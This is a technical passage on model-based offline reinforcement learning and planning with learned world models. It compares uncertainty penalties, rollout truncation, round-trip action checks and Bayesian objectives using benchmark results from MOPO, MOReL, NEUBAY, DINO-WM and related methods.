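MOReL averaged 64.4 on 12 D4RL tasks, while MOPO averaged 36.6 with its original settings. MOReL scored higher on all eight Hopper and Walker2d tasks, and MOPO scored higher on all four HalfCheetah tasks. These results don't show that stopping is better than a penalty, because the two methods also used different policy optimisers and rollout lengths. MOPO's scores also improved greatly once Lu and colleagues tuned its settings.

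### Ending the rollout without a punishment

The last column of the table shows what can go wrong if a rollout ends when the vehicle enters unknown ground. The brief crossing now has the lowest cost, 5, because costs stop accumulating at that point. The planner would steer the vehicle to the nearest unknown state to avoid the remaining costs.

Fang and colleagues end their rollouts in a state with a reward of zero instead of MOReL's large negative reward. Whether this discourages the policy from leaving the data depends on the sign of the task's rewards. A robot that earns a positive reward for each step it runs is still punished, because it loses all its later rewards. In a task where every step has a negative reward, the same rule would encourage the policy to leave the data, because doing so would avoid the remaining negative rewards.

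A rollout can also stop before the task ends, and a critic then estimates the remaining return. Ni and colleagues' disagreement threshold does this. The optimiser can then exploit errors in the critic's estimate at the last state, which is the edge-of-reach problem.

MBPO, the 2019 method that MOPO builds on, relies on short rollouts alone, which give errors little time to accumulate. But limiting the number of steps doesn't limit how unfamiliar the actions are. In the lorry example, the model starts from a recorded gap of 20 metres and, after a single step, predicts a gap of 21 metres when the true one is 15. The critic therefore learns from this error even if rollouts are only one step long.

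### Stopping rollouts while the model is learning

In all these methods, the stopping rule affects how the policy learns or plans. A designer can also use uncertainty to stop rollouts while fitting the model itself. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, using recordings of the four-legged robot ANYmal-D in simulation.

Many models of this kind learn by predicting a whole rollout and comparing it with the recording. Early in training, the later steps of a long rollout are mostly accumulated error, so training on them improves the model little. Zymla and colleagues used a network with five output branches and ran each rollout for at least four steps, then stopped it once the branches' predictions differed by more than a threshold. Rollouts became longer as the model improved. The table gives prediction error after training,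 in standardised units.

| Rollout length during training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| 8 steps after a warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Stopped by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The adaptive rule gave the best long predictions and reached the accuracy of the fixed 32-step method with 72 per cent fewer rollout steps. However, the gain came from lengthening the rollouts gradually. When Zymla and colleagues recorded the lengths from an adaptive run and replayed them without measuring uncertainty, the model was just as accurate. Uncertainty was useful for finding a good schedule but was not needed once the schedule was known.

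They then trained walking policies inside the models, using a penalty like MOPO's. The adaptive model did not clearly improve on the fixed-length one, even though it made better long predictions. Changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ had a visible effect with both models. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. As $\lambda$ increased, the gap between the reward in the model and the reward in the simulator narrowed.

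A more accurate model therefore did not replace the penalty in this test. But the narrower gap is only partial evidence that the penalty helps. A larger $\lambda$ also lowered the task reward the policy earned in the model, which would narrow the gap even if the policy did no better in the simulator.

### A grasp that never happened

Robot policies trained inside video models can exploit an error that is particularly hard to detect. The policy proposes movements, the model generates a video of the result, and a second network classifies the video as a success or failure. If the gripper would miss an object in reality but the video shows the robot lifting it, the policy receives a reward for the miss.

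Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, measured how often generated videos get such outcomes wrong. They recorded robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave seven video models the first image and the recorded movements, then compared each generated video with the real recording. About 40 per cent of the attempts that people controlled had failed. In one example, the real gripper missed the fruit, but the model generated a successful grasp.

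All the models followed the arm better than the object. On recordings of AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the arm over the first 30 seconds but 45.4 for the object. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. In one drawer-pulling video, the arm's path was close to the real one, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open.

The errors grew over longer videos. Cosmos 3's overall score fell from 54.0 for the first 30 seconds to 26.6 for whole episodes of about two minutes, and the score of the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell from 73.9 to 63.3. Duan and colleagues had included failures in the AgiBot training data, at about 20 per cent of attempts, so that models would not learn to always expect success. The low object scores suggest that this was not enough.

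Variance between models is a poor way to detect a false grasp. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, so different models should agree about most of the moving pixels. If a closing gripper is usually followed by a lifted object in the training data, the models may also agree about the object and all be wrong. Even if they disagree, the object may cover only 1 per cent of the image, so their disagreement adds little to a variance averaged over all pixels. If success depends on a few millimetres that the camera can't resolve, the outcome is effectively random for the model, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty is meant to exclude that randomness.

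Duan and colleagues did not measure disagreement between models on missed grasps, so this explanation is an inference from the errors they found. A designer could reduce the problem by measuring variance only around the object, or in the predicted success, but neither method would detect an error that all the models share.

### Giving doubtful successes less reward

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a separate detector to recognise unreliable video. They first generate videos of movements that a robot has already carried out, so they can compare each eight-frame clip with the real footage. A clip's score gives equal weight to the similarity of its visual features, its depth, the motion of objects and its image quality. The detector learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the robot's commands and two earlier images, so it can score new clips without real footage.

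Unlike ensemble disagreement, the detector can learn to recognise an error that every copy of the video model would make, because its training scores come from comparison with reality.

During policy training, the detector gives each clip a score $H$ between 0 and 1, with higher values for less reliable clips. The method then changes the reward $R$ to

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $H = 0.8$, a success worth 1 is worth 0.76. A failure is worth 0 whatever its score. A subtracted penalty could make a false success worse than an honest failure, but this multiplication can't do so while $\alpha$ is at most 1.

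This limitation can matter more than the formula suggests. The training algorithm runs eight attempts in parallel and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If only one of $N$ attempts has a reward $\hat R$ above zero, the group's average is $\hat R/N$ and its standard deviation is $\hat R/\sqrt N$, so that attempt receives

$$\frac{\hat R - \hat R/N}{\hat R/\sqrt N} = \sqrt N\left(1-\frac1N\right) \approx 2.5 \quad\text{for } N=8.$$

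Because the size of the reward cancels, a lone false success strengthens the policy's behaviour just as much after the correction as before it. The correction only has an effect when other attempts in the group also earn rewards. On hard tasks, where real successes are rare, the optimiser can still learn from false ones.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. The policy had learned from a single demonstration of each task before training in the video model. The table gives success rates after 200 training steps.

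| Tasks | Before training in the video model | Without the detector | With the detector, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training in the video model rather than from the detector. The detector raised results by 8 points on one group of tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered them by 2.4 on the third. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised the result for the Goal tasks to 66.2 per cent, so this method also needs a weight that suits the task. On a real G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with the detector and 29 without it, which is weak evidence that the detector helps.

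In a small test on 50 clips labelled by people, the detector scored an unreliable clip above a reliable one 94 per cent of the time. Low image quality alone did so only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the unreliable clips tended to look better. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the score that the detector learns to predict. The detector is also a learned network, so a policy may find false successes to which the detector gives a low $H$, especially once the policy's movements differ from those in the detector's training data.

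### Shorter predictions and newer data

*WoVR* changes where rollouts start and when the video model learns, and its reward does not include uncertainty. Some rollouts begin just before the point where the policy tends to fail, for example when the gripper is about to close. The model then doesn't have to predict the earlier steps, so it accumulates less error before the decisive part of the task. After a first round of policy training, the improved policy controls the robot, and the model learns from the new recordings.

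On four groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. A method that trained in a fixed video model reached 50.9 per cent with the same amount of data. On two of the groups, the full method averaged 82.5 per cent. Starting every rollout at the beginning of the task lowered this to 79.7 per cent, and replacing the new recordings with an equal number from the original policy lowered it to 77.5 per cent, so the new data helped because they showed what the improved policy did.

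Before the video model's update, the policy's success rate could keep rising in the model while lagging in the test environment. After the update, the two rates were closer. The new recordings could correct false successes that every model in an ensemble might have missed. But collecting them required more time on the robot, which the offline setting doesn't allow. Between updates, the policy still receives the full reward for any grasp that the model wrongly shows as successful.

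## Planning by search through a learned world model

A planner can exploit its model's errors in a single search just before it acts, whereas a policy does so over many training updates. Because the search improves its plan in steps, researchers can stop it after any step, carry out the current plan and compare its real cost with the predicted cost.

### The cross-entropy method

Many planners use the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM. It starts with a broad normal distribution over action sequences and narrows it towards sequences with a low predicted cost:

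1. Draw a few hundred action sequences from the distribution.
2. Roll each sequence out in the model and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest cost, for example the best tenth.
4. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the sequences kept.
5. Repeat from step 1. After the last iteration, return the mean as the plan.

In the lorry example, the first sequences brake and accelerate at random. If the model is accurate, the ones that brake early have the lowest cost, so the next iteration mostly samples sequences similar to them.

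With a latent world model, the goal is often an image of the desired result, and the predicted cost is the distance between the last predicted state and the encoded image. The planner commonly samples 300 action sequences per iteration, keeps the best 30, and runs for 30 iterations, which takes 9,000 rollouts per plan.

At every iteration, CEM again selects the sequences with the lowest predicted costs, and these predictions are noisy. If a sequence is selected because the model underestimates its cost, similar sequences probably share the error, and the next iteration samples more of them.

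### High predicted reward, falling true reward

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, gave an early demonstration of planners exploiting a learned model, using the simulated HalfCheetah. As the planner optimised a plan by following the model's gradients, the plan's predicted reward stayed high while its true reward fell. Planning with the cross-entropy method (CEM) had the same problem to a lesser degree. Neither planner exploited the model when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, which has only one control and which the model had learned well.

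They also planned 30 hours of operation for a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. Although the model had learned from about half a million recorded steps, the optimised plan switched the valves abruptly, and the reactor's actual pressure exceeded its limit.

Their remedy is a penalty on unfamiliar parts of a plan. They add random noise to short windows of recorded states and actions, then train a network $g$, called a *denoising autoencoder*, to remove it. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible network satisfies

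$$g(x) - x = \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the density of the noisy recordings. The correction points towards more familiar windows and tends to be larger for stranger ones. The planner adds $\alpha\lVert g(x)-x\rVert^2$ to the cost of each window, where $\alpha$ is the penalty weight.

Boney and colleagues argue that a planner won't exploit the autoencoder's own errors, because the network models the slope of the log density directly. But that slope can also be zero where data are rare. If half the recorded cars keep to the left lane and half to the right, the slope is zero midway between the lanes, so even a perfect autoencoder would not penalise a car for straddling the lane marking.

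On the reactor, the penalised plan reached the target faster than a controller designed by engineers. The HalfCheetah experiments used ensembles like those of Chua and colleagues. There, the penalty raised CEM's average reward from 10,955 to 12,967, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. The effect on the gradient-based planner was much clearer. Its plans drove the simulator into unstable states without the penalty but achieved a reward of 12,796 with it. Averaging over an ensemble was therefore not enough to protect against this stronger optimiser.

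The penalty also discouraged exploration when the controller collected its own data. This is at least partly why the controller learned quickly for about ten episodes and then stopped improving.

### Plans that work and are then lost

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a longer search makes a plan worse, using three latent world models released by other researchers: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach the position shown in a goal image. The model predicts one state for each block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. They ran CEM with DINO-WM on 148 of these problems and executed the plan from every iteration without replanning.

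Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 iterations and fell to 39 per cent after 30. The predicted cost kept falling over those 30 iterations, while the true cost rose after the eleventh. Doubling the search to 60 iterations lowered success to 28 per cent.

Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model wrongly predicts that it will reach the goal. They define a planner's *adversarial rate* as the share of problems that its final plan fails, counting only problems that the plan from at least one iteration solves. On Wall, CEM found a working plan for 122 problems during the search, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52 per cent.

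Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the rate ranged from 0 to 68 per cent. It was 14 per cent or more in seven combinations, 6 to 8 per cent in four, and 0 in the other two. In both of those, CEM planned with DINO-WM, once to push a T-shaped block and once to steer a ball through a maze. Some of the thirteen used *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), a planner that averages all its samples, giving more weight to those with a lower predicted cost.

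The adversarial rate can overstate the damage, because a problem counts as solved even if only one of 30 plans worked, perhaps by luck. In the Cube task, where a robot arm moves a cube, CEM with LeWM had an adversarial rate of 16 per cent, but its success rate fell only from 68 per cent at the best iteration to 64 per cent at the last. On Wall, luck is not the main explanation, because the typical true cost also rose.

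Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidate plans from a single iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10 on Wall, when two candidates differed in predicted cost, 85 per cent of that difference was also present in their true costs. By iteration 20 this had fallen to 44 per cent, so CEM was choosing mostly on model error. This is probably because the candidates had become similar by then, leaving few real differences to choose between.

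Limiting every action to the range in the training data helped on Wall, where it lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 per cent and raised success from 39 to 52 per cent. On Cube, only 3 per cent of the actions had been outside the range, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16 per cent. The model there mispredicts combinations of actions that are each within the range. The limit also lowered final success slightly on Cube and from 77 to 70 per cent on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

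### Detecting a bad plan and avoiding one

A novelty score computed from the predicted states might reveal which plans will fail. To test this, Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and scored its plans from later iterations, some of which still worked. They measured the chance that a failed plan receives a more novel rating than a working one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

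The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores was 0.56 and 0.63. These scores fail because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted final state looks like the goal, which is an ordinary state. Two scores based on the size of the planned actions did little better, with at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube.

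These scores did not include ensemble disagreement, so the result is not direct evidence against it. The test was also stricter than it needed to be for judging a penalty, because it required scores to identify failed plans after the search had finished. A penalty only has to make bad candidates rank lower, on average, while the search is choosing between candidates for the same problem.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, had already used a novelty score this way. They trained an autoencoder to reproduce the states in the training data, and CEM added its reconstruction error to the cost of each predicted state. With DINO-WM models trained on deliberately small datasets, the distance between the final and desired arrangement fell by 7 per cent for loose particles, 27 per cent for a rope and 42 per cent for a cloth. They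 tested only five scenes per task, and each figure is for the best of four penalty weights.

Tian and colleagues tested a standard uncertainty penalty, ensemble disagreement, on Wall only. They trained four more predictors and penalised plans on which these and the released one disagreed. Success after 30 iterations rose from 39 to 61 per cent, which more than made up for the loss from searching too long.

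This result is more surprising because the Wall failures came from a mismatch in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the agent's position, and the failed plans exploit this error with actions that are too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success to 82 per cent and cut the adversarial rate to 5 per cent.

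This error is not epistemic uncertainty, because more recordings with the same fault would not remove it. Networks trained on the same wrong labels should all make the same error. Their disagreement may have helped because their predictions differ for actions larger than any in the recordings, but Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation. The fault also makes the results on Wall with DINO-WM a poor guide to how much damage a long search does when the data are sound.

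### Reading the actions back

In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) check whether a plan's actions are consistent with its predicted states. They use an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers which action led from one state to the next. The planner applies it to the predicted states and adds any mismatch between the inferred and planned actions to the cost. This improved planning across four world models and six tasks.

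Such a check can detect an error that every member of an ensemble shares. In the lorry example, the recorded gaps grew after drivers eased off, so an inverse model would probably infer from the falsely growing gap that the car had slowed down. In the plan, the car holds its speed, and this mismatch would raise the plan's cost.

Tian and colleagues adapted the idea to models that predict one state per block of five actions. Two states a block apart don't determine the five actions between them. Suppose an agent's position on a line changes by the sum of its actions. If it moves 5 units, it may have taken five steps of 1 or uneven steps that add up to 5. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average for each action, which might be 1. The table compares two plans for which the model predicts a movement of 5.

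| Planned block | Squared mismatch, action by action | Squared mismatch of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, 3, −1, 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 25 |

The uneven block really does add up to 5, so the prediction is right. The even block adds up to 10, so the prediction is wrong. Comparing single actions penalises the correct prediction more than the wrong one, while comparing sums penalises only the wrong one. In general, for a block $a$ of $k$ actions and an inferred block $\tilde g$,

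$$\lVert \tilde g - a\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{k}\lVert s(\tilde g) - s(a)\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde g^{\perp} - a^{\perp}\rVert^2,$$

where $s$ is the sum of a block and $\perp$ marks what remains after subtracting the block's average from each action. The last term penalises uneven blocks even when the model is right. On TwoRoom, a small network explained 96 per cent of the variation in the sums but did no better than a constant guess on the single actions.

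Their *round-trip check* therefore compares only the sums. With $r(a)$ the average squared mismatch over the blocks of a plan, CEM minimises

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\, \frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the current candidates, so the meaning of the weight $\beta$ doesn't depend on the units of cost and mismatch. The next table shows the success of the final plan without replanning.

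| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate without the check | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
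| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with an adversarial rate of 14 per cent or more, and lowered it in five of the other six. If the search isn't exploiting the model, the extra term mainly draws the search away from the goal. A designer can find out which case applies by measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems. But measuring it requires executing every intermediate plan, and Tian and colleagues also chose $\beta$ by running plans on separate problems, so neither step is possible with recordings alone.

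The gain on Reacher was small despite the high rate. Its actions are torques on a jointed arm, and their effects don't simply add up within a block.

On Wall, planning with the check succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the ensemble penalty and 56 per cent for stopping CEM at its best iteration. The check added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time on the tasks where Tian and colleagues measured this. But with 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell to 65 per cent, so a longer search still found errors that the check missed.

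Replanning reduces the benefit of the check. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and then lets the agent plan again. After two plans, CEM succeeded on 88 per cent of problems without the check and 89 per cent with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70 to 81 per cent, while on TwoRoom it made little difference (85 and 87 per cent). Most published tests of these models use replanning, which can hide how often a single search ends in a bad plan.

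The check compares the arm's predicted motion with the commands, so it may miss false grasps like the one Duan and colleagues found, where the two can still match.

### Retraining the model

A designer can also change the model, rather than the planner's cost, so that the planner has fewer model errors to exploit. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this with DINO-WM.

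In one, they let a gradient-based planner choose actions, ran those actions in the simulator and retrained the model on the states that really followed. In the other, they changed each recorded state $z$ and action $a$ slightly, in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained it to predict the recorded next state $z'$ anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \big\lVert f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\, a+\delta_a) - z' \big\rVert^2\Big],$$

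with a limit on the size of the changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$. The table gives success rates with replanning, in per cent, from 50 trials per task.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, retrained on states it reached | Gradient planner, retrained on perturbed inputs | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
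| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

Retraining on the states that the planner reached helped only on PointMaze. This is unexpected, because new data should correct the predictions that misled the planner. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that retraining did not reduce the gap between predicted and real results. They think the problem is the shape of the predicted cost, which has many small dips where a gradient-based planner gets stuck, and that missing data may not be the main cause. Training on perturbed inputs makes the model respond less sharply to small changes and smooths out many of these dips.

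The evidence against collecting new data is limited, because the retraining was a single pass over between 500 and 6,000 plans, and the planner may have found new errors afterwards. The policy in *WoVR*, described earlier, did benefit when its video model learned from new recordings.

Training on perturbed inputs needs no simulator, so it also suits the offline setting. It let the gradient-based planner match or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. But the perturbations are small, so this training adds no information about manoeuvres far from the recordings. It can also make a model worse for another planner. On Wall, when CEM planned once and executed the whole plan, success fell from 74 per cent with the original model to 30 per cent with the retrained one.

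### An explicit uncertainty penalty in the planner

A planner can also subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward at each step, as MOPO does. Kim and Sreenath (2026) plan this way in *WOMBET*, with the variance of an ensemble's predictions as the penalty. The planner collects experience on one task to help a robot learn another. After planning, they keep only trajectories with high return and low average uncertainty, and recompute the rewards for the new task. A second learner then starts from this data and practises the new task in simulation.

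Kim and Sreenath describe the penalised return as a provable lower bound on the real return. The proof follows Yu and colleagues' argument and needs the same assumption about the uncertainty estimate, which Kim and Sreenath do not test. In their experiments, learning gets worse when the uncertainty filter, the return filter or both are removed. They don't compare planning with and without the penalty, so the results can't show how much the penalty contributes.

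*Keep it Simple* (Power and Berenson, 2021) gives more direct evidence. In its simulated task, two robot arms hold a rope by its ends and must bring its middle into a narrow gap between two obstacles, whose protrusions can catch the rope. The planner, a form of MPPI, treats the rope as a rigid rod, which is accurate when the rope is taut but wrong when it is slack. During its first trials, the robot learns where the rod model is unreliable, and the planner adds a penalty there.

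Without this learned uncertainty, the robot succeeded in about 46 per cent of trials, and nearly all the failures came from the rope catching on a protrusion. With it, success reached 80 per cent after 20 trials. The robot learned to pull the rope taut first, which made the simple model accurate enough to use. The learned uncertainty also helped the robot track the rope's position, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect on planning. On a real robot, success rose from 30 per cent before any practice with the rope to 80 per cent after ten trials.

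The penalty in *WOMBET* measures uncertainty about the next state, but a planner can also penalise uncertainty about value, as MOBILE does in policy learning. *Dream-MPC* plans by following the model's gradients and subtracts the disagreement among several value networks from the predicted return, using the same weight for all tasks. This targets errors in the estimated return beyond the planning horizon, which a penalty on next-state uncertainty would miss.

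## When avoiding uncertainty costs too much

An uncertainty penalty discourages untried actions, whether or not they are bad. If the drivers in the recordings were poor, the best manoeuvre may be one that none of them tried, and a strong penalty stops the controller from using it.

### The arm that nobody pulled

Ni and colleagues demonstrate this drawback with a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers, or arms. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise pays nothing. Arm 0 pays half the time. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls, all of arm 0, so it holds no information about arm 1. A game lasts 100 pulls.

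Each network in an ensemble learned to predict each arm's average payout. The networks made similar predictions for arm 0. For arm 1 their disagreement was about ten times as large, with some predictions above 0.5 and others below it.

Suppose the disagreement is 0.02 for arm 0 and 0.2 for arm 1. If a network makes a very favourable prediction for arm 1, a payout of 0.99, the penalised reward is $0.99 - 0.2\lambda$, compared with $0.5 - 0.02\lambda$ for arm 0. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.7, arm 0 still scores higher, so the penalised agent pulls it a hundred times, whatever arm 1 would have paid. A few wins on arm 1 wouldn't change this, because the penalty depends only on the fixed dataset.

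Ni and colleagues also trained an unpenalised agent that remembers its earlier pulls and their payouts. It practised on the different networks' versions of the machine and learned to try arm 1 briefly before settling on the arm that seemed better. They tested it on machines where arm 1 paid out 1, 30, 55, 70 or 99 per cent of the time. When arm 1 was worse, the agent earned slightly less than a heavily penalised one because it spent some pulls finding out. It earned more when arm 1 was better, because the heavily penalised agent never discovered that.

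We can calculate the trade-off for a cruder strategy that pulls arm 1 ten times and continues with it only if at least six of those pulls pay out. The table shows expected winnings over 100 pulls.

| How often arm 1 pays | Always arm 0 | Always arm 1 | Ten trial pulls first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Always | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Average, if all rates are equally likely | 50 | 50 | 60.2 |

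The trial loses at most about 5 and can gain 50. Both fixed strategies average 50, so the extra 10 comes entirely from changing behaviour after seeing the results. The gain also depends on having enough pulls left to use those results. The same strategy gains only about 1.1 in a game of 20 pulls and nothing in a game of 10.

The average of 60.2 is based on the assumption that all payout rates are equally likely, which can't be confirmed from the dataset. The networks' predictions for arm 1 depend on their random starting weights and their design, so their spread is not evidence about real machines. Ben-Haim's objection to Bayesian remedies, that the probabilities need a source, applies here too.

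### The average model and the worst one

Let $\eta_m(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ if model $m$ is correct, and let $\mathcal M$ be the set of models that fit the recordings. The *worst-case* objective chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{m \in \mathcal M} \; \eta_m(\pi).$$

The *Bayesian* objective instead weights each model by its probability given the data $\mathcal D$, and maximises the average:

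$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m \mid \mathcal D)}\big[\eta_m(\pi)\big].$$

In the bandit, the worst-case objective selects arm 0, which guarantees 50, whereas the trial strategy guarantees only 45. The Bayesian objective selects the trial strategy. Here the policy must be able to use its whole history of states, actions and rewards, because the history contains evidence about which model is correct.

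A penalty is a softened form of the worst case. To show this, Ni and colleagues imagine an opponent who replaces the distribution $p$ of the next state with a less favourable one, $q$, but pays $\alpha$ for each unit of difference between them. With $V$ the value of the next state, the result is

$$\min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[V] + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \Big\} = -\alpha \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_p[V] - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\operatorname{var}_p(V).$$

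The last expression is an average minus a variance penalty with weight $1/(2\alpha)$. A very large $\alpha$ penalises the opponent's changes so heavily that it leaves the plain average. A small $\alpha$ brings the result close to the strict worst case, but the approximation is then no longer accurate.

Ni and colleagues also prove that the Bayesian policy can beat the worst-case policy by a definite margin. They prove this by constructing a bandit whose data rarely include the better arm, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are among real datasets.

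### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies the Bayesian objective to simulated robots. It trains a policy with a memory as follows:

1. Choose one of 100 learned models at random and keep it for the whole rollout.
2. Start from a recorded state, and give the policy the recorded history up to that point.
3. Run the policy in the model until the 100 models disagree more than they do about any recorded state and action, or until the episode ends.
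4. Train the policy and its critic on the recorded history and the rollout together.

On 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the maximum was between 256 and 1,000.

Without a penalty, the critic's estimates can grow far too high because of the edge-of-reach problem. Long rollouts limit this. Over a rollout of $H$ steps, the estimate for the first step builds up to

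$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j\, \hat r_j \;+\; \gamma^H Q(h_H, a_H),$$

where $\hat r_j$ are the model's predicted rewards and $Q(h_H,a_H)$ is the critic's estimate after the last step, given the history $h_H$. As $H$ grows, discounting shrinks the weight of that last estimate, so the total depends more on predicted rewards, which are usually less inflated than the critic's estimates.

To test this, Ni and colleagues replaced the uncertainty cut-off with fixed horizons. On the 12 D4RL locomotion tasks, the average score was 80.1 with the cut-off, 70.6 with a fixed horizon of 256 steps, 24.8 with 10 steps and 14.8 with 3. Long rollouts are essential to this method, and the cut-off adds a smaller benefit.

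Rollouts of this length also need a model whose predictions don't grow uncontrollably. NEUBAY uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales the network's internal features at every step and so limits how far one prediction can move the state. The distance from the starting state can then grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. In 16 of 18 tests without layer normalisation, the largest errors exploded. The technique limits only the predicted movement, so it prevents absurd predictions but doesn't make the others accurate.

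NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty, but other parts of it restrain the policy. The cut-off ends rollouts in unfamiliar regions, and the critic's targets use the lower of two estimates. Recorded data also make up at least half of the training weight on 27 of the 28 datasets for which Ni and colleagues list settings. They describe using a large share of recorded data as a softened way to limit trust in the model.

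### Which data favour which approach

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The table compares its average scores with the highest average they list for any other method.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| The same robots, less varied data (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| A robotic hand (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 |
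| A four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on 3 of them. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with better and fairly varied behaviour, and only 3 of the remaining 15, where the behaviour was reasonably good but narrow.

A method that averages over models has difficulty when the data cover only a narrow range of behaviour, because little constrains the models outside that range. Using fewer models also lowered its average D4RL score, from 80.1 with 100 models to 65.9 with 5.

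A more direct comparison adds a penalty to NEUBAY and changes nothing else. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the disagreement, divided by the average disagreement on the recordings. The table omits the hand and maze datasets on which NEUBAY scored close to zero.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
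| Adroit (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered the averages on all four benchmarks. With random recordings of the two-legged Walker2d, for example, the score fell from 34.1 to 0 at $\lambda = 5$. But a weak penalty nearly doubled the score on random recordings of Hopper, from 24.5 to 48.2, and a penalty of 1 raised the score for a hand that spins a pen from 20.8 to 35.9. The comparison also favours $\lambda = 0$, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without a penalty, using the true simulator.

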